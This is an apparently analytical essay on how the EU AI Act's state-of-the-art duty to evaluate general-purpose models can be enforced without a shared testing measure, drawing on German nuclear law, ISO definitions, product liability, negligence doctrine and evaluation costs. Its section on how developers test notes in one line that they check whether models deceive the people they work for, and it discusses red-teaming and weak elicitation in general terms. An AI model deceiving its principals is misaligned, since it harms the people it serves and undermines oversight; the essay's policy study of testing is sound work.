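# State-of-the-art and cost duties on AI developers: enforcing them without a shared benchmark

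## The duties, the testing they govern and the missing measure

A state-of-the-art duty is a legal duty that requires what current knowledge or technique makes possible, instead of a fixed list of steps. European law has long used such duties in product safety, pollution control and data security. It often pairs them with cost-proportionality duties, which allow the cost of a measure to be considered in deciding whether the law requires it. In 2024 the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, extended this approach to AI developers. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But developers, regulators and scientists have not agreed on what good testing consists of. They lack a shared measure, meaning an agreed public statement of adequate practice against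 which anyone could judge a developer's testing. Without one, it is uncertain whether the duty can determine how much testing is enough.

### General-purpose models and how developers test them

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system". Article 55 applies to models, while several of the Act's other duties apply to systems.

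The Commission sorts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, with actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models must document their testing and its results,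 with an exemption for some open-source models. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them to the state of the art.

Before release, these developers commonly test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks, whether it can carry out long tasks without supervision, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Developers also try to defeat the model's safeguards or provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming or adversarial testing. Model evaluation covers any test of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) defines evaluations more narrowly, as empirical tests that give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. It separates evaluation from risk assessment, which identifies possible harms, their severity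 and their likelihood, and sets out what an organisation will accept. Evaluation then tests whether the anticipated failures occur, and how often. Article 55 has a similar division, with evaluation in point (a) and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks in point (b).

El Filali and Bedar describe three kinds of testing method. Automated scoring checks a model's answers against a key, or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to options A, B, C and D. It is cheap and repeatable, but it can overstate the ability of a model that happens to suit the format. Human judgement ranges from informal probing by a developer to marking by subject experts, which is the most reliable but too slow and expensive for continuous use. The third method is to have one model grade another, which scales well but carries the grader's biases into the result. These methods are not straightforward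 to apply to AI agents, which are models that take many steps and use tools. Even with a good average score, an agent may be too unreliable to use if it fails every few runs, so testers have to examine repeated runs and the whole course of each one.

Every one of these methods measures a model together with its test set-up. El Filali and Bedar note that a model that has learned to expect one prompt format may fail badly when given plain text, and details as small as spacing can shift scores considerably. A vague task description or a faulty test environment can also make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities in a test, for example with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). It matters especially in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score suggests that the model is safe. A developer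 that puts little work into elicitation will tend to find its model safer than it is, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the tester did too little to bring it out.

### The wording of the duties

The AI Act contains three relevant state-of-the-art duties. The most similar duties in older EU laws are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and health.

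| Duty | What it covers | Words on the state of the art | Names cost? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | No | Since 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, by 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 8(1) | Requirements for high-risk AI systems | "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies" | No | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
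| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Yes | Since 2 August 2026; for older systems, since 2 December 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 32(1) | Security of personal data | "taking into account the state of the art" | Yes | Since 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 21(1) | Cybersecurity of essential and important entities | "taking into account the state-of-the-art" | Yes | Through national law, due by October 2024 |

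The dates for the AI Act reflect an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves deadlines and changes neighbouring provisions but leaves the wording of Articles 8(1), 50(2) and 55 unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives the current timetable, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the grace periods for older models and systems. As of December 2026, Article 8 is the only duty in the table that does not yet apply.

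The legislators explain that delay in the preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), where they cite the late preparation of technical standards for high-risk systems as one cause of a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They gave providers of those systems more time but did not postpone Article 55, even though its text presupposes "standardised protocols".

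A provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) serves this purpose. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and providers that follow it are presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

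Unlike similar provisions, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act does not mention cost. Article 50(2) of the Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces in full, lists "the costs of implementation" among the limits on the marking duty, and GDPR Article 32 and NIS2 Article 21 use nearly the same words. A regulator could argue that the legislators left cost out of Article 55(1)(a) deliberately, since they included it in Article 50(2). A provider could answer that proportionality is a general principle of EU law and needs no mention.

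The phrase also plays a different role in Article 55. In the European Commission's *Article 8*, as in the GDPR and NIS2, the state of the art is something to take into account alongside other factors, such as a system's purpose or the risk. In Article 55, the protocols and tools must themselves reflect the state of the art. This requirement covers the instruments of testing but doesn't mention the amount of testing, so it may be less strict than it looks. Article 55 also omits the words "generally acknowledged", which appear in Articles 8 and 50(2), and so leaves open whose acknowledgement counts, if anyone's. The European Commission has also used the phrase in its everyday sense, describing systemic risks as those of "the most advanced (i.e. state-of-the-art) models", and a model can be state of the art in that sense even if the tests it goes through are outdated.

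### Rules, standards and two kinds of benchmark

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. The lawmaker decides in advance what counts as too fast, and a driver can check compliance by glancing at the dashboard. "Drive with care" is a standard: drivers must judge for themselves what care requires on a wet road at night, and a court decides afterwards whether they judged well. (A harmonised standard, despite its name, is a technical document, and a precise one works more like a rule.)

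The AI Act uses both rules and standards. The threshold of 10^25 operations is a rule, since a provider can count operations before it releases a model. Rules in this field tend to become outdated. The amount of compute that distinguished the most capable models when the legislators set the threshold may not do so a few years later, and they gave the Commission power to change the figure. Article 55(1)(a) is a standard, so changes in testing practice can alter what it requires without an amendment.

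A law that required specific testing would have had to name the tests. El Filali and Bedar think regulators have been reluctant to do this because evaluation is technical, changes quickly and depends on each system's design, so detailed rules would soon be obsolete. They find the same restraint in the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe what counts as sufficient evaluation. The history of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, supports their explanation. MMLU was once the accepted measure of a model's professional knowledge, but the leading models have now effectively solved it, so a regulator would learn nothing useful about them from a statutory pass mark. Designers of new tests now aim for questions on which the best models initially score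 between 0.1% and 10%, because a test that starts at 80% leaves little room to measure progress.

That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against including other requirements. A duty to report how many attempts the model had at each task, for example, would not go out of date when scores rise.

Standards also depend on a shared understanding of what they require. "Drive with care" works tolerably well because a century of common practice and decided cases has given drivers, police and judges a shared picture of careful driving. Model evaluation has much less shared understanding to draw on. El Filali and Bedar write that the Act makes evaluation a legal obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning", which leaves providers to define the testing that the duty is meant to discipline. Case law has had little time to develop, since the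 Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Act does provide for "regulatory learning", which lets authorities adapt how they apply it as they gain experience. But Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that the many bodies involved lack a clearly defined technical basis for sharing information at scale. If they are right, experience with one model may do little to clarify what the law requires of the next.

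The word "benchmark" has two senses here. To a machine-learning researcher, it means a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, such as SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. "Benchmark test" is a clearer name for this. In ordinary speech, a benchmark is a measure for judging conduct, and model evaluation has no shared measure of this kind, despite its many benchmark tests. Adding more tests would not by itself supply one, because a shared measure would also have to cover how testers run them, how much elicitation they must do, and which results call for further work.

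### Four questions about the scope of testing

Deciding how much testing is enough involves several separate decisions: which risks to test for, which methods to use, how much effort to spend and when to stop. Article 55 gives developers more guidance on some of these than on others.

The Act gives the most detail on risks. It requires providers to test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and it defines systemic risk. But the definition is so broad that two providers could read it in good faith and list quite different risks. Effects on "society as a whole" could include election manipulation, mass unemployment or emotional dependence on chatbots.

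The article requires standardised, up-to-date testing protocols and names one technique, adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the preamble that explains the Act, adds that the testing may be internal or independent and external, "as appropriate". Neither text ranks benchmark tests, expert judgement and trials with human participants, although these can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

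The wording of Article 55 is least specific about effort. Suppose two providers use the same set of hacking tasks. One tests its model over a weekend, with a single attempt at each task and no tools. The other spends six weeks, fine-tunes the model for the purpose, gives it professional software and allows a hundred attempts. Their scores may differ enormously, yet both can say that they used a recognised, current test. Whether the first provider has breached Article 55 depends on what a "protocol" includes. If it is only the list of tasks and the scoring method, the first provider may have complied. If it also covers the number of attempts, the tools and the elicitation, a state-of-the-art protocol requires a certain level of effort. The second reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since a test without elicitation is a poor way to identify a risk, but it only helps where testers have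 agreed on a level of effort to include.

Under Recital 114, providers should perform "the necessary model evaluations", in particular before they first place a model on the market. This sets a deadline for testing but does not specify what result would allow a provider to stop. A developer might stop when scores fall well short of a danger threshold, when further elicitation no longer raises them, or when the launch date arrives. The first two reasons depend on test results, while the launch date depends on the company's commercial plans. The wording of Article 55 does not expressly forbid a provider from stopping because the launch date has arrived.

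## What "state of the art" means in law

In European medical-device law, "state of the art" need not mean the most advanced solution. Nistor (2022), in *State of the Art in MDR IVDR*, contrasts this with the dictionary sense, "the most advanced, sophisticated, innovative version of a thing". Legal uses of this and closely related phrases differ mainly in how much acceptance a technique needs before it counts. Some tests require that most practitioners already endorse it, while under others a single credible publication may be enough. The AI Act does not define the phrase. The Code does, and places the state of the art beyond best practice, but readers have to look to older legal traditions to interpret the Act itself.

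### Germany's three levels and the Kalkar judgment

German law grades technical duties on three levels, and the best-known account of them comes from a dispute about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The state's higher administrative court thought this too vague for a technology with such serious consequences, and that parliament had to write more concrete criteria for fast breeders. The German Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

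The judges compared three phrases that a legislator might use. "Generally recognized technical rules" (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) are the least demanding. An agency can apply them fairly easily because it only has to find out what most practising technicians think, but majority opinion lags behind the technology. The "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) is more demanding because it can include techniques that are not yet generally recognized or confirmed in practice. This keeps the duty closer to current technology but makes it harder for agencies and courts to establish the facts. The Atomic Energy Act uses the most demanding phrase, the state of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*), which ties the duty to scientific knowledge itself. According to the full German text of the judgment, the authority must therefore refuse the licence if scientists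 consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet achieve it.

Each step up this ladder brings the duty closer to current knowledge and makes a breach harder to prove. This matters for AI testing because current knowledge changes fast and few people other than the developers can establish what it is.

The objection to all three phrases is that they let officials make decisions that belong to parliament. Under German constitutional law, parliament must settle fundamental questions itself, above all where basic rights are at stake. The German Constitutional Court answered that parliament had done so when it chose to permit nuclear energy and set the conditions for a licence. How precise a statute must be depends on its subject, and technical safety is hard to regulate precisely. The judges conceded that open wording leaves a "regulatory deficit" that agencies, and courts if someone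 sues, have to make up. They still preferred it to rigid rules. Such rules, if anyone could write them, would be "regression at the expense of safety", because they would keep protection at one level while knowledge advanced.

The court took a similar view of the risk that remains after every precaution. An authority may grant a licence even if it cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the probability it accepts must fall as the possible harm grows more serious. The court left it to the executive to decide how much risk is acceptable in a given case.

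This is probably the best judicial defence of the technique that the AI Act's legislators used, but it relies on prior licensing, which Article 55 lacks. A German authority examined the Kalkar reactor before anyone could run it, and decided what the open phrase required of that reactor. Under the AI Act, no authority licenses a general-purpose model before release. The provider, which the duty is supposed to constrain, is therefore the first to make up the regulatory deficit by interpreting "state of the art" in its own case, although the AI Office may disagree later.

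The German ladder also does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, since EU law gives its terms their own meaning across all member states. It still helps to sort the Act's phrases. "Generally acknowledged state of the art", in Articles 8 and 50(2), combines the general recognition required at the lowest German level with the name of the middle level, "state of the art". Article 55 uses only the middle level's name.

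### Consolidated practice in standards and medical devices

Engineers who write technical standards use a more cautious definition. It comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's *state of the art* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the definition, which describes the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on "the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Because the findings must be "consolidated", a striking result that nobody has checked does not yet count.

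Guide 2 also has a counterpart to Germany's lowest level. Electropedia's *acknowledged rule of technology* (2013) defines the term as a technical provision that a majority of representative experts acknowledge "as reflecting the state of the art". Expert agreement here is evidence of the state of the art, whereas in *Kalkar* it marked a lower level of duty. Under a note to the definition, a document that interested parties have prepared through consultation and consensus is presumed to be an acknowledged rule at the time of its approval. This is a practical way to settle arguments if such a document exists and the experts are representative. However, a handful of companies employ many of the people who have tested the most capable AI models before release, so a majority of experienced experts could consist largely of the regulated companies' own staff.

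Medical-device law is one example of the cautious definition in use. ISO 14971, the standard on managing the risks of medical devices, introduced a definition of "state of the art" in its third edition (ISO, 2019). The definition repeats the wording of Guide 2 and comes with a note, quoted in Johner Institute's *State of the art*. According to the note, the phrase covers what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine", which is not necessarily the most technologically advanced solution. Another name for the concept, also given in the note, is the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

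Articles 8 and 50(2) of the AI Act use the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the model of EU product-safety law, so there is a good case for giving the phrase the meaning it has in medical-device law, which is accepted good practice. The argument is weaker for Article 55, which refers only to "the state of the art". The legislators knew the longer phrase and did not use it there, which suggests that a testing method can reflect the state of the art before it is generally accepted. On the other hand, Article 55 asks for "standardised" protocols, which may imply some acceptance, since standardising a method takes time. But the text also supports reading "standardised" to mean only that a provider must run its tests in a fixed, repeatable way.

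Even for medical devices, a written standard leaves many questions unanswered. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. BSI's *Standards and the state of the art* explains that guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group treats the latest edition of a standard as reflecting the state of the art, whether or not the EU has officially listed it. But under the same guidance, following the latest edition does not guarantee compliance with the legislation.

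The same gap is likely to appear under the AI Act. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The preamble ties that level to the general state of the art, but they found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or case law to clarify it. Their main example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well across the whole population. Further research into the app cannot settle whether a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, or by how much, so someone has to decide. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming harmonised standards to focus on procedure and leave such choices to providers and eventually to enforcement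 agencies, because European standard-setters tend to avoid hard normative questions.

A duty defined by consolidated practice therefore requires little where no such practice exists. If experts don't generally acknowledge any method of testing for a new risk, a provider could truthfully say that it met the generally acknowledged state of the art in testing for that risk.

### The most advanced knowledge in product liability

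In product-liability law, by contrast, general acceptance does not matter. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a person injured by a defective product must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. The producer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence, though some call it the "state of the art defence", which can be confused with the standards above.

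The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The United Kingdom's statute protected a producer if nobody could have expected "a producer of products of the same description" to discover the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into ordinary negligence, since a company could point to the usual precautions in its industry. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would misapply the rule. But the court interpreted the defence strictly. The test is the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", regardless of the industry's practices or what the producer actually knew.

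Knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The European Court of Justice recognised that this condition would be hard to interpret and left national courts to resolve the difficulty.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the judges, had tried to be more specific in an opinion quoted at length in an English judgment on infected blood, *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001). Tesauro thought that one isolated scientific opinion about a hazard was enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if every other expert disagreed. But he would not hold a European manufacturer to research that an academic in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a journal that never left the region. His test was whether the information had a realistic opportunity to circulate. The English judge, who did not have to decide the point,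 found the Manchurian example unhelpful and suggested that unpublished research kept within a company's own laboratory was a better one.

In the blood case, blood services had known since the 1970s that some donated blood, perhaps 1% to 3% in the United Kingdom, carried the virus later named hepatitis C, but for years they could not tell which bags were infected. The judge also held that the defence covers unknown risks and does not protect a producer that knew of the risk but could not find it in a particular bag. A court in Amsterdam had been more lenient in 1999, when it accepted the defence for blood with an HIV infection too recent for the screening test to detect. Under the English approach, an AI developer would have difficulty relying on the defence because it had failed to detect a known type of dangerous ability.

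The defence is a limited guide to Article 55. It determines who pays after an injury, rather than requiring anyone to test anything. It concerns whether someone could have discovered a defect, while the AI Act also requires providers to reduce the risks they find. Courts have also had few chances to refine it. The European Commission (2000) notes that member states could choose to hold producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and the Italian research foundation Fondazione Rosselli later found that use of the clause in Europe was "still rather limited".

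AI will probably give the courts more work. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It keeps the development-risk defence, and its preamble adopts the Court's formula of the most advanced accessible knowledge. But knowledge can now count if it emerged after the product went on the market, while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply software updates retains control. For the purposes of this defence, a company that runs its AI system on its own servers and updates it every few weeks must therefore keep following the literature after release, whereas a carmaker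 in 1990 could stop once it had sold a model.

### Industry custom and the tugboat radios

American negligence law reached a similar position on industry practice much earlier. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided a case about barges that sank in a storm with their cargo. The cargo's owners sued the barge owner, who in turn sued the owner of the tugs, according to Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper*. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather forecasts that stations broadcast twice a day. A radio cost little, but according to Casebriefs, only some tugs carried one and there was no custom of doing so.

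Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote that a trade's common practice is usually a fair guide to what is prudent, but that courts ultimately decide what care requires. A whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Later judges have sometimes read this case more narrowly than its most famous sentences suggest. In 1972 a federal court in Ohio treated it as an exception, saying that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology has made that custom look negligent (passage reproduced in the case-law database vLex). Even this narrower reading would cover much of AI testing, where better methods regularly expose the weakness of older ones.

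The *T.J. Hooper* rule is most useful where an industry is small and its members watch one another, because they can all save money by omitting the same precaution. Developers of the most capable models fit that description. If a test counted as state of the art only once it was common practice, these developers could keep the law's testing requirements low without any explicit agreement.

### One elicitation technique at four stages

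Suppose a laboratory is testing whether its model can break into computer networks. With ordinary prompts, the model completes 15% of the tasks. The laboratory then fine-tunes it on a few hundred worked solutions and has a second model criticise each failed attempt before the next one. The score rises to 55%. The laboratory keeps the technique to itself for six months, then posts a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. Two university groups then reproduce the gain on other models. Eventually every large developer uses the technique.

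No court has applied any of the older tests to elicitation, so the table gives the most plausible reading of each.

| Test | Stage at which other developers must take account of the technique | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules (Germany) | Common practice | Most practitioners must accept it |
| ISO/IEC Guide 2 | Reproduction | Findings must be consolidated |
| Generally acknowledged state of the art (ISO 14971) | Common practice, or shortly before | It must be generally accepted good practice |
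| State of the art (Germany) | Preprint if the evidence is strong, otherwise reproduction | It needs no general recognition or practical confirmation |
| State of science and technology (Germany) | Preprint | The duty follows scientific knowledge |
| Development-risk defence (EU) | Preprint | One accessible source can be enough |
| *The T.J. Hooper* (United States) | No fixed stage, once the technique is available | A court judges the precaution itself, whatever the custom |

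Unlike the rest, the development-risk defence never makes the technique obligatory. A developer may ignore the preprint, but if the technique would have revealed a defect that later injures someone, the developer cannot argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

For Article 55, reproduction looks like the most defensible stage. A protocol that only its inventors have run is hardly "standardised", and many new preprints contain mistakes, so a regulator should not punish developers for ignoring every one. Waiting for common practice has the drawback that the tugboat case exposed, and it would also be slow, since a developer could release several models before the last of its competitors adopted the technique. A developer could still dispute whether a reproduced result applied to its own models. The university groups in the example probably worked with smaller, openly available models, and the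 developer could reasonably reply that nobody had shown the gain on a model like its own. However, it could check for itself in a few days, which weakens the reply.

The legal tests are harder to apply to secret methods. While the technique is unpublished, no test in the table fairly binds the laboratory's competitors, because they don't know about it. But the laboratory itself knows that its ordinary test finds 15% where a better one finds 55%. If it reported only the lower figure to the AI Office, it could hardly claim to have tested "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", as Article 55 requires, even if its protocol was standard. The objective tests handle this case poorly because they disregard what a particular company knows. Their designers wanted to stop producers from pleading ignorance and did not consider a producer that knew more than the rest of its field.

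Under such a rule, the laboratory that searched hardest for a better method would have to meet a higher standard than its competitors, and a cautious lawyer might advise it not to search. If it published the method, its competitors would have to meet that standard too, but the laboratory would lose a commercial advantage and might teach outsiders how to bring out a dangerous ability.

Every test in the table requires the technique once it reaches common practice. Even then, a developer that fine-tunes for an afternoon and one that fine-tunes for a month can both say they used it. The definitions can establish when a technique becomes part of the duty, but none of them sets how much of it a developer must apply.

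### Who decides, and at what date

The traditions also differ on who decides what counts as state of the art. Guide 2 relies on representative experts, and *The T.J. Hooper* leaves the decision to the court. German nuclear law gives the main role to the licensing authority. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court, ruling on a reactor at Wyhl, relied on *Kalkar* to hold that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegründung*, a brief against another German nuclear plant, cites the ruling. Under the AI Act, the Commission assesses compliance through the AI Office, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. Those courts usually allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, so they would give weight to its reading of "state of the art". But the German judges deferred to an authority that had done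 its own risk assessment. The AI Office would have a weaker claim to that deference if it had only read the provider's report.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the choice of judge. To use the development-risk defence in product liability, a producer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, so the defence fails if the state of knowledge remains unclear. An authority that wants to fine a company normally has to prove the breach. On the same scientific evidence, a developer might therefore avoid a fine under Article 55 and still be unable to use the defence.

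Guide 2 ties the state of the art to "a given time" and presumes a consensus document is sound only as of the date its drafters approve it. A testing standard from 2026 might therefore be a poor guide to the state of the art in 2028. The 1985 Directive assessed the state of the art at the time the producer put the product into circulation, which protected the producer from being judged in hindsight. In *Kalkar*, the German Constitutional Court expected the executive to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge changed, and held that parliament might have to reconsider its original decision.

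Article 55 sets no date for judging the state of the art. Since the preamble calls for evaluation before a model first reaches the market, the fairest standard for those tests is what testers knew at release, excluding results too recent for anyone to have used. A preprint that appears a month later cannot turn an adequate test into a breach, but it can be a reason to test again, because the provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks continues after release. If the technique in the example became public while the model was still in use, the provider could defend its original 15% as an honest result for its time, but could not keep relying on it for long.

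## What implementation cost and proportionality allow a developer to leave undone

A tester can almost always try one more prompt or run one more trial, so a duty to test needs a limit. Companies and lawyers often call that limit "proportionality". The word covers at least four ideas, and a provider can satisfy one but not another.

Suppose the AI Office thinks that a provider should have run a larger hacking test. The provider might answer that the test would have cost more than the harm it could prevent, which weighs cost against the reduction in risk. It might instead answer that it could not afford the test, but that defence depends on its own means and would not be open to a richer competitor with an identical model. Or it might answer that the risk was minor and a modest test was enough. Under this last argument, the effort required depends only on the risk, so a grave risk calls for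 thorough testing even if it is expensive.

Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law that binds public authorities, so a provider could invoke it if the AI Office ordered the test. The EU's courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary (meaning that no less burdensome measure would work as well), and whether its burden is excessive compared with the aim. The principle restrains the AI Office and does not directly define what the provider owes, but it can affect the provider's duty because the courts interpret legislation in line with general principles where the wording allows.

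### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for weighing cost against risk comes from Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat radio case. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour while a tug was moving other barges. One of the six, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

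Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He thought no general rule could settle when an attendant must be aboard, because the danger varied with the weather and the crowding of the harbour. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

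B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges during the short January days of wartime, that an accident was foreseeable, and that the attendant had no excuse for his absence. The owner should therefore have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay at night.

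When the precaution is a test, P has to be the reduction in the probability of harm from running the test, because a test prevents harm only if it reveals a danger and the provider responds. Read literally, the formula would then excuse a provider from testing if it would release its model whatever the result, since the test would not reduce the risk. A court could avoid that by assuming that the provider would act on the results.

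### Gross disproportion in British law

British workplace-safety law demands more than the Hand formula. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The accepted meaning of those words comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", so the owner must take a precaution even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

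A draft checklist from a pipeline operators' association, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), turns this into a formula. An employer may omit a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

With a factor of 1, this is essentially the Hand formula. A higher factor makes it harder to refuse a precaution because of its cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no algorithm for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE also notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross. The factors are a regulator's working convention, and some practitioners question their basis in *Edwards*. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in SHP, a magazine for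 safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act, under which an employer's breach can be a crime.

In 2005 the European Commission challenged the British wording because it let employers take the cost of precautions into account. A 1989 EU directive makes employers responsible for keeping workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". That duty does not mention cost, and the directive's preamble says safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". The United Kingdom replied that employers had to prove gross disproportion and that its courts ignored an employer's financial position.

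The Commission lost *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007) in the European Court of Justice, but the judges did not endorse weighing cost against safety. Much of the Commission's case was that employers must be liable for accidents even without fault, which the directive does not require. The Commission did not explain clearly enough how far the directive's safety duty extends or how British law fell short of it. According to Old Square Chambers' *Being Reasonable* (2020), the Advocate General also rejected strict liability but examined the British test more critically than the judges did.

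### What evaluations cost

Applying either formula to AI testing requires knowing roughly what the tests cost. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) describes one of the best-documented examples, a trial by the research group Active Site. In 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with access to language models or a group with only the internet. For eight weeks the participants attempted basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. The models did not significantly improve their success across the three core tasks combined.

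Leading biology benchmarks have cost comparable sums, according to METR, though developers can reuse them on new models. Running an existing automated test once is usually much cheaper, but the cost rises quickly when testers repeat it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) shows this increase with figures for tests of AI agents.

| Evaluation | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
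| Active Site's trial with novices | $1.9 million; four people for over a year | METR |
| LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark test | $2.9 million | METR |
| VCT, a virology benchmark test | About $0.4 million | METR |
| Nine agent benchmark tests on nine models, run once | About $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| The same tests, run eight times | About $320,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
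| PaperBench, in which one agent replicates 20 research papers | About $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

Repeating test runs is expensive but hard to avoid, because a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. In one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times. Saving money on computing can also hide a model's abilities, much as weak elicitation does. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that limits on an agent's computing budget change its measured ability. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

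These sums are small beside the cost of development. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the most advanced models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Active Site's whole trial would have cost less than 1% of a $200 million programme.

Time is harder to find. METR reports that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now had days to examine a model, down from weeks.

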